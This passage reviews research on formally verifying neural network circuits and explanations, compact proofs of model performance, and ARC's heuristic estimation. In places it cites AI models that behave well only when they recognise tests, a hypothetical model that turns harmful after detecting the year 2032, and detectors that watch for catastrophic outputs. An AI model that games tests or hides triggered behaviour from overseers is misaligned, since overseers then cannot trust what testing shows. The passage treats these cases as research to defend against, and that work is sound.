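An automated circuit discovery program removes the parts of a network that don't seem to affect its output, and the parts that remain are the circuit. Its weakness is that it compares the outputs of the network and the circuit only on sample inputs. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.9), for x between 0 and 1, and suppose the program replaces the second unit with zero. If the samples are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the output doesn't change, so the program concludes that the first unit is the whole circuit. But at x = 1 the network returns 1.1 and the circuit returns 1.

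### Comparing a circuit with its network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) keeps the same loop but replaces the samples with a verifier. A verifier normally examines one network, but this question involves two, the full network and the circuit, so the method places a copy of the circuit beside the network and treats the pair as one larger network. The paper calls this a siamese encoding. The verifier can then search for an input on which the two halves disagree by more than a chosen tolerance, δ.

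They use this pairing to prove two guarantees. For the input guarantee, both halves receive the same input, and the parts left out of the circuit stay fixed at some constant, such as zero. The condition is that, for every input z in the region,

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ.

In the small example above, a verifier with a tolerance of 0.05 would reject the circuit and could return x = 1 as a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would accept the circuit.

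The patching guarantee responds to a common criticism of circuit discovery, which is that the replacement values are arbitrary. A network may never produce a zero at some component in normal use, so its behaviour with a zero there may not mean much. Here the two halves receive different inputs. The circuit works on a fixed example x, while the network runs on any input z in the region and passes the activations of the left-out parts to the circuit. The condition is that, for every such z,

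|circuit(x, with the other parts as they are for z) − network(x)| ≤ δ.

In the example, the left-out unit can take any value from 0 to 0.1. If x is 0.5, the circuit's output therefore ranges from 0.5 to 0.6, while the network's output is 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.1 is again just enough.

Both guarantees depend on the region, which in the experiments consists of small neighbourhoods around particular images. Even a certified circuit may therefore not match the network on an image outside them.

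### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers generally prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to interpret, but an algorithm that stops removing components may not have found the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, from weak to strong, and illustrate them with a network of six components. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. The components compute:

- v₁ = x₂
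- v₂ = x₁
- v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

XOR gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, so equal values cancel. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, which leaves x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it returns x₂ for every input.

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
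|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The term "locally minimal" can be misleading because a smaller part of the circuit may still be faithful. In the circuit made up of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing any one component makes the circuit unfaithful, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself.

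Stronger standards take more tests to meet. Trying every possible circuit in a network of 100 components would take about 10³⁰ tests. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced the quasi-minimal standard, which needs very few, in their 2025 study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery. If a program removes components in a fixed order, the circuit is faithful at the start and unfaithful once nothing is left, so some removal in between must break it. The program can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 10 tests for 1,000 components. A single pass through the components takes 1,000 tests, and the repeated passes that guarantee local minimality can take up to around a million. These differences matter a great deal when each test is a call to a verifier that may run for minutes.

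A single pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network lacks this property, since v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if a circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs is also allowed.

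To find the smallest faithful circuit, the program looks for groups of components that a faithful circuit can't leave out entirely. For example, if a faithful circuit must contain a or b, and also b or c, then b alone meets both requirements. In general, the smallest set that includes at least one component from every such group is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding all the groups usually takes too much computation, so in the experiments the program considered only groups of up to three components. This still gives a minimum size for any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit from a single pass was exactly that size, which proves that it was as small as possible.

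### What the experiments found

Hadad and colleagues ran the single-pass algorithm on four small vision networks, once checking circuits with samples and once with α,β-CROWN. Each method produced 100 circuits per network. The components were single neurons for MNIST and image filters for the rest. "Robust" in the table means that the circuit satisfied the input guarantee throughout the region.

| Images | Robust, sampled | Robust, certified | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
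|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

The 100 percent figure follows from the method, because the program removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative. They agreed with the network on the inputs used to find them, but most disagreed with it on some nearby input, and on TaxiNet more than nine in ten did. Published circuits for language models are also based on samples. These results don't show that such circuits fail equally often, since the networks and tests are different, but they are a reason not to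 infer that a circuit is faithful because it scores well on examples.

The guarantee required only 2 percent (traffic signs) to 26 percent (digits) more components, but finding a certified CIFAR-10 circuit took almost 50 minutes, about 13,000 times as long as finding a sampled one.

The results for the patching guarantee were similar. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero satisfied it in 38 to 58 percent of cases, and those found by setting them to average values did so in 33 to 63 percent. The certified circuits all satisfied it and were about the same size. For digits they were slightly smaller, averaging 17 components compared with 20 and 19 for the other two methods. Finding a certified CIFAR-10 circuit with this guarantee took 90 minutes.

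Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and expect their method to scale as verifiers do. That is reasonable, but the method is unusually demanding for a verifier because the paired network is larger than the original, and the verifier has to examine a new version of it for each component that the program tries to remove.

### What a certified circuit establishes

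A certified circuit's output is proven to stay within δ of the network's for every input in the region. If someone then proves that the circuit's score for "stop sign" never falls below 10 in that region, it follows that the network's score never falls below 10 − δ there, and no one has to analyze the components outside the circuit to establish this.

Here, "certified" means that α,β-CROWN returned a favourable verdict. This is a slightly weaker guarantee than Marabou's proofs provide, because α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the 2026 competition.

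Even a perfect certificate does not show what the circuit means. It identifies 19 filters, but a person, or an AI agent that assigns meanings to components, still has to work out what they respond to. The XOR network suggests that this question may not have a single answer. One circuit, v₁, just reads x₂. Another, made of v₂ and v₄, combines x₁ with a comparison of the two inputs. Both match the network perfectly but share no components, and they would lead to different descriptions of the network's method.

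The certificate confirms that the circuit is a good stand-in for the network in a certain region, but not that the network is safe there. If the network mistakes a damaged stop sign for a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit has to make the same mistake. A safety argument that uses the certificate therefore also needs a separate claim about what the network ought to do in that region.

### Explaining a single decision

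The same cycle of removing and testing can explain a single decision by selecting parts of the input instead of parts of the network. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) defines an explanation as a set of input features, such as pixels, that is enough to guarantee the decision. As long as those features stay fixed, no change to the others, up to a chosen size, can alter the decision.

Given an image with nine pixels, the program VeriX lets the first vary and uses a verifier to check whether the network's decision could change. If it couldn't, VeriX lets the second vary as well, and then the third. If the decision could change once the fourth varies too, VeriX adds that pixel to the explanation and keeps it fixed from then on. In Wu and colleagues' example, the final explanation consists of pixels 4, 5 and 8. For each of these, the verifier also supplies a counterexample, a slightly altered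 image that the network classifies differently.

A neural network verifier can be used to produce an explanation that a program has checked and a person can look at. For a handwritten 2, the explanation includes parts of the blank background as well as the stroke, because ink in those places could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. Methods without a guarantee can miss such dependencies. Wu and colleagues give the example of a tool that attributes a skin diagnosis entirely to the patient's lesions when the result also changes with skin tone, which hides a bias. But a verified explanation covers only one image and small changes to it, and it shows which pixels matter but not how the network uses them.

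Producing an explanation can also require a call to the verifier for every pixel. A newer algorithm, FaVeX, saves time by testing some features in batches and reusing results from earlier calls. It can produce useful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units.

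## How understanding a network shortens a proof about it

Neural network verifiers work from the weights alone, without any account of how the network does its job, and they mostly prove claims about small regions of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an account reduces the computation needed to prove something about every possible input. On a very simple task, it reduced the computation by a factor of millions, but the proofs that took less computation also established less.

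### Running the network is already a proof

Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, just as checking every entry proves a claim about the hospital's dose table. Running it on only half the inputs and finding every answer correct proves that its accuracy is at least 50 percent. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no work, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. None of these proofs requires understanding how the network works.

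Gross and colleagues wanted more accuracy for less computation. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights whatsoever,

C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the network with those weights.

The proof about a particular network is this argument plus a record of running C on the network's weights. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the amount of computation C performs. The researchers count C's arithmetic operations and work out how quickly that count grows with the size of the network and its input. They measure a bound's tightness as the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

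Length here means the work of checking a proof, not the time people spend studying the network to find it. In March 2025, Gross told podcast host Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that the mathematical argument was still on paper, although a proof assistant could handle it. For now, a person has to check that part.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, each from a different random starting point. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

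Such a network gives each of the 64 possible answers a score and outputs the answer with the highest score. Three paths through the network contribute to the scores. The attention path sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets, the copying path turns the weighted numbers into scores, and the direct path adds to the scores an amount that depends only on the last number.

Gross and colleagues found that larger numbers get more weight and that the copying path favours the number with the most weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. If the input is 30, 12, 31, 5, then 31 gets about 77 percent of the weight and 30 gets nearly all the rest. The input 30, 30, 31, 30 is harder because 31 gets only about 53 percent. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter.

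The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on every input.

The next proof uses the division into paths and the fact that the network succeeds by giving most of the weight to one number. Attention produces a weighted average, so two different distracting numbers together can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of them could alone. To show that the network gets 10, 20, 50, 7 right, the program therefore only has to check simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 7 and 20, 20, 50, 7, which contain only one number besides the largest and the last. There are about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. The program assumes the worst-case order, and it counts the original input as wrong if the network could fail on any of the simpler ones, even if the network actually gets the original right. Gross and colleagues call this proof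 cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using the discovery that a number's weight depends mainly on its size. If the largest number is 50, numbers up to, say, 40 get so little weight that the program can treat them all as one case and assume that each harms the answer as much as the worst of them. The program also assumes the worst case for the direct path instead of checking every pairing of last number and largest number.

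Assuming the worst case for each quantity separately can be far too pessimistic, as it was for the two ReLU units that could not both reach 1 at once. When two quantities depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues reduce this pessimism by first adding the average of one to the other, then taking the worst case only of what remains. This raised the accuracy that a sub-cubic proof could establish from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

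The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | One number gets most of the weight, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Weight depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | A single pattern describes nearly all of the attention path | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
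| Sub-cubic, cheapest attention | The same pattern, found without multiplying out the weights | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

A variant that also minimizes computation on the direct path proves only 28.3 percent. The last three proofs in the table require about the same total computation because the researchers found no real shortcut for the copying path, which still accounts for much of that total.

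The cubic proof uses computation far more efficiently than brute force, which would cover only about one input in four million with the same amount of computation. The advantage grows with longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and establishes an accuracy of 88.4 percent.

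These proofs hold even if the researchers' account of the network is wrong. For example, if a network sometimes gave more weight to smaller numbers, contrary to that account, the program would return a lower number, which would still be a correct lower bound.

Gross and colleagues also tried to measure how much understanding each proof uses. They counted the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof's account of its structure is right. Brute force leaves 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained.

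### Why small leftovers are hard to dismiss

The fall from 67.5 to 31.6 percent comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Before the network computes its attention weights, it computes a score for each pairing of a last number with another number. The scores form a 64-by-64 table. If every entry were a row factor times a column factor, the table would have rank one, and 128 numbers would describe all 4,096 entries.

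A standard calculation splits any table into a sum of rank-one tables and gives the size of each, called its singular value. For the attention scores, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. In the largest component, the row factor barely changes with the last number, while the column factor rises with the size of the other number. "Larger numbers get more attention" therefore describes the table almost completely. Proofs of the same length could establish higher accuracy for networks that fit this description more closely.

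The network stores matrices of weights rather than the table itself, which is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them would show directly that the leftovers are tiny. The proofs that need the least computation avoid that multiplication because their computation for the attention path is supposed to grow only in proportion to the number of weights. They extract the main pattern from each matrix separately and then have to bound the effect of multiplying the four sets of leftovers together.

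Suppose each leftover entry were +1 or −1 at random, and each of the three multiplications added up 32 products, as in these networks. Every entry in the final table would then be a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. Most would cancel, leaving a total of around 181, the square root of 32,768. A proof that can't show that they cancel has to allow for a total of 32,768, which is about 181 times too large. In the real networks, the simplest worst-case calculation overestimated the leftovers by orders of magnitude and proved nothing useful about accuracy, so the 31.6 percent depends on more careful methods.

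For this task, someone could just multiply the matrices. In most networks that isn't possible, because nonlinear functions such as ReLU come between them. Gross told Filan that a proof then has to consider all the ways those functions might interact, which can take as much computation as running every input. He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. Some poisons kill in minute doses, so a full explanation would have to describe the growth processes and also establish that no molecule in the body acts like one of those poisons. Interpretability researchers usually study the structure they find in a network and spend much less time ruling out harmful structure that might also be there.

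Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical rather than worst cases, an approach that ARC, which funded their project, has pursued.

### Proofs that expose a bad explanation

Compact proofs can also test explanations that seem convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. In two follow-ups, researchers tried this on networks that other teams had already studied.

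In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given any two of the 120 possible rearrangements, a network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had looked inside such networks and explained them differently.

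Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. The networks represent rearrangements as movements that permute a small set of points in space, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Their proof uses this in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which it prefers the right answer to any wrong one.
3. For each pair of rearrangements, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
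4. Count the real network as correct wherever the margin is larger than that difference.

The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it once is enough to check the second step for every pair. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, versus 2.20 seconds for brute force, and the gap would widen for larger sets of rearrangements.

The proof established an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks in that half deviated from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of points it called for. Among the 55 networks with no such deviation, the average bound was 91.7 percent. A proof built on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0 percent for every network.

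A high bound is strong evidence that an explanation is right and nearly complete, but a bound of zero doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that the earlier explanation contains real observations and that their own translation of it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

The second follow-up, by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, concerns arithmetic that wraps round at 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Researchers had known for some time what went into and came out of the network's middle layer of 512 neurons, but they had confirmed what the layer did only by running every input through it. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c,

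∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is a whole-number multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, and because the cosine repeats, the wrapping takes care of itself. Each neuron acts as one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. The network does this for four values of k at once.

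This explanation let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error for all inputs without trying them one by one. The computation takes no longer than reading through the layer's weights. They proved that the error is at most 48 to 70 percent of the size of the integral, depending on k, but the true error is only 3 to 5 percent. It is that small because the rectangles overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and these errors largely cancel. The researchers could not find a way to prove this with little computation. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck trying to shorten a proof, he found that he had not understood the part of the network involved.

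These results cover only the middle layer, and all the tasks have exact mathematical descriptions. People wrote each kind of proof by hand, which would be hopeless for a language model that does thousands of different things.

### Towards language models

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross also worked, attempts to produce such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is an extra network trained to summarise the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few "features", often with recognisable meanings, and then to reconstruct the activity from that summary. The proof starts by calculating how well the model would perform if the reconstruction were perfect. It then bounds the error of the reconstruction, layer by layer:

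error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. The method works in principle for any model with a crosscoder, but the errors multiply. If each of four layers could magnify an error tenfold, an initial error of 0.01 might become 100.

The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. The bounds were useful within a single layer but vacuous for the whole model. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30 percent of the input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the share to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Reducing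 the overlap makes a proof easier, but the full model is still too difficult.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, get closer to practical language models by proving narrower results. They use a verifier to bound how far interpretable stand-ins for the layers of GPT-2 and other open models can differ from the original layers when a sentence is reworded. Each bound covers a single layer and only inputs near a given sentence. The gap grows in later layers, but retraining one stand-in with the verifier's help cut its bound by about 90 percent. This again suggests that a proof is easier to get by changing what has to be explained than by explaining it unchanged.

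Gross told Filan that he didn't expect compact proofs about ordinary deployed models, beyond those that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few almost identical cases. He saw no fundamental obstacle to compact proofs if developers were willing to retrain a model to fit the available explanation, which might be worth doing where the stakes were very high. Later work gives no reason to think he was too pessimistic.

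### Whose understanding?

In the same interview, Gross called finding reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. If that is right, a machine checker does not remove the need for understanding, because whoever finds the proof must understand the network even though the checker doesn't.

The experiments support only the weaker claim that understanding helps, because people designed all 102 strategies for the largest-number task from an explanation they already had. A search program might find a short proof that relies on a regularity in the weights that no person would recognise as an explanation. The obstacles to shortening the proofs repeatedly turned out to be gaps in understanding, which supports Gross's view, but only on toy problems.

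The understanding could also come from a machine. Gross proposes asking an AI model to find proofs that are both short and tight. He thinks this is a better target than descriptions of neurons, which are hard to grade, because a model can't score well with an explanation that is merely plausible. The program that Wu and colleagues wrote already takes an explanation as part of its input and never returns a figure above the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. An untrusted AI could therefore supply the explanation, just as an untrusted producer supplies the proof in proof-carrying code.

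People might then have a proof that a network works without knowing how it works. They could try to learn this from the proof, but even a "compact" sub-cubic proof involves about 2 million operations. Gross acknowledges that somebody might read an AI-written proof to the end and feel they had learned nothing. He regards this as a problem of translating mathematics into terms a person can follow, and expects it to be solvable if the proof is short enough. Essentially all the work in these proofs goes into bounding the difference between the real network and the idealised one, so a person could study the much simpler idealised network and leave the error bounds to a program.

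Gross also has a reason to want people to read the proofs. Since nobody can define safety exactly, he suggests proving a crude substitute, such as that a second AI model would judge every output harmless. A short proof would identify the parts of the first model that matter most for passing this test, and people could then see whether it passes because its outputs are harmless or because they only look harmless. Filan suspected that the best explanation of a very capable model would have to describe a lot of complicated problem-solving. Even if Gross is right, people would have to study the proof to get this benefit, because a machine check would only show them that the second model would approve.

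For guarantees about behaviour, Gross would rather prove things about an AI's output than about the AI itself. In a critical system, he would have a model write ordinary code instead of putting the model in charge, because the code takes less compute to run and is much easier to verify. In early 2025 he thought the leading models could already do most of the reasoning for routine software proofs, and he was founding a company with Agrawal to automate them. The 2026 proofs about 123 software libraries support that judgement. Compact proofs about networks have advanced much more slowly.

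## Mathematical explanations that are not proofs

Compact proofs lost much of their accuracy because of small leftovers in the weights. These leftovers almost certainly cancel, but nobody could prove that without a lot of computation. In the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton treats this as a general problem with proofs and concludes that guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

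ARC therefore wants a different kind of explanation, written in a formal language. It could be as large as the network itself and, in ARC's words, "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". An algorithm would use it to estimate, for instance, how often the network does something dangerous. The estimate would lack the certainty of a proof, but ARC hopes this approach will work for networks that are too large for proofs.

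### Presuming independence

Such estimates assume that things are unrelated until somebody points out a relation. ARC calls this the presumption of independence. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect unless someone has found one, whereas a proof would have to rule that out.

The small network from the discussion of verifiers, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how a later discovery can change such an estimate, although it could not invalidate a valid proof. Suppose x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus gives each unit's output a variance of 0.341, without running the network on any input. If the units were independent, their variances would add, so the first estimate for the variance of y is 0.682. Suppose someone then notices that the two units are never positive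 together, which gives them a covariance of −0.159. The variance of y includes this covariance twice, so the estimate falls to 0.363, which is correct. The first estimate was reasonable given what people had noticed, but it was nearly twice the true variance.

Estimates of this kind also differ from test results. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) is labelled +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average label. Suppose that among 1,000 numbers chosen at random, 520 are labelled +1 and 480 are labelled −1. Sampling would give an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator treats the labels as balanced and unrelated by default, so the 1,000 known labels provide no information about the rest.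 Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

The second answer is much closer. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Winer wrote, implies that the labels cancel almost as well as coin tosses. The average of a billion tosses is typically about 0.00003 from zero.

ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A model that can recognise tests may behave well only in tests, and a mechanistic estimator avoids the error of generalising from them. The same rule can produce estimates that look perverse. Suppose a network returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs that someone tries, and the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. A mechanistic estimator would change its answer only by the tiny share that those hundred inputs contribute to the average.

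Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It approximates the leftovers instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are.

### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation is not simply valid or invalid, so ARC judges it by surprise accounting. This method measures, in bits, how unlikely a fact still looks to somebody who has the explanation, then adds a penalty, also in bits, for the explanation itself. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from flips of a fair coin have 10 bits.

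Hilton applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each pass the same 8 inputs through seven gates in three layers, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

**No explanation.** Each output might as well be a coin toss, and 256 tosses that all come up TRUE carry 256 bits.

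The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying that it is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Each TRUE output then takes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, to encode, so all 256 take 106.25 bits and the total is 107.25 bits. This explanation still predicts about 64 FALSE outputs, so it is far from a proof.

At each of the 8 inputs, exactly one half of the circuit has a NOT gate. At the other 7 pairs of matching places, the halves either both have a NOT or both lack one. These 15 observations take 15 bits to state. Matching signals therefore start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. Roughly speaking, a pair of matching gates preserves this opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and destroys it if they are the same. We have not yet checked which is the case, so each layer halves the estimated correlation, which is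 −0.125 after three layers. The final OR gives FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, and the probability of that falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or 0.21875. TRUE therefore has a probability of 0.78125, and 256 TRUE outputs take 91.17 bits to encode.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this for 7 pairs takes 7 bits. This pairing keeps the two halves opposite at every layer, because "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)". The bottom half therefore always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

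| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation also happens to be a proof, and it leaves nothing more to find. Hilton chose the top half of the circuit at random. This fixed the 7 gates and 15 possible NOTs in the bottom half, and Hilton made the final gate an OR. These 23 choices were not left to chance, and they match the 23 bits.

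By this standard, a lookup table, such as a dose table with no rule behind it, is an acceptable explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that also trains networks. The example suggests this could be difficult, because noticing the NOT gates lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, even though the later breakthrough depended on it. A search that pursued only large, immediate gains might have abandoned that step.

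### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has mostly pursued an easier goal than full understanding. It wants mechanistic estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

Let M be a kind of network and θ its weights. Given a context c and an input x, both random, the network returns a number, M_θ(c, x). An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε, and has to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over every x. The ARC conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle, is that every kind of network M has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

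1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. G's squared error, averaged over contexts, satisfies
E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs. If ε is 0.01, G has to do as well as averaging 10,000 runs. The context prevents the explanation from just containing the answer, because an explanation that has to help with randomly chosen questions about a network must describe the network.

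According to the principle, an explanation exists, but it is no help if nobody can find it. In a second version, an algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation alongside it, in a comparable amount of time. This might double the cost of training. Winer argues that tracking the training is probably necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like that, studying them after training would be hopeless.

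The third condition has no formal definition. As a possible substitute, ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, if only by a logarithmic factor. This property is purely formal, so AI systems could have searched for estimators that have it. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked in Lean. They call the counterexample only a small negative sign for the matching sampling principle, which it does not refute. But ARC still cannot state its central conjecture exactly, so nobody can yet give it to a proof checker.

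### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's best results are about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the average output of a simple layered network with random weights, the state in which training begins. The algorithm passes a summary of the activations from one layer to the next, without ever running the network. The summary starts with the activations' means and covariances, and can also include higher-order terms that describe how the activations depart from a bell curve.

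For networks n units wide with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof assumes simplified activation functions and a small enough ε. They also tested ReLU networks 256 units wide. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. However, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

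*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

ARC's methods are weaker on deep networks. In June 2026 ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on these methods using any approach, and predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then quadrupled the networks' width and halved their depth to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. The best possible algorithms may still avoid sampling, but the contestants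 had not found them at the original depth.

Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed. Hilton would consider just matching sampling on that network a major breakthrough. In August, the abstract of the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described this target as "surprisingly difficult to achieve". A language model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times larger than the 432-weight network.

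### Estimating rare catastrophes

Sampling is least useful for failures too rare to appear in any test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be very rare among test inputs but become common later.

ARC's plan begins with a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that study another model's output at length and return 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. An estimator would then calculate how often the detector returns 1 over some distribution of inputs, and developers would train that model to lower the figure. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly by sampling would take about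 10¹⁸ runs, but three million are enough to measure the conditions separately.

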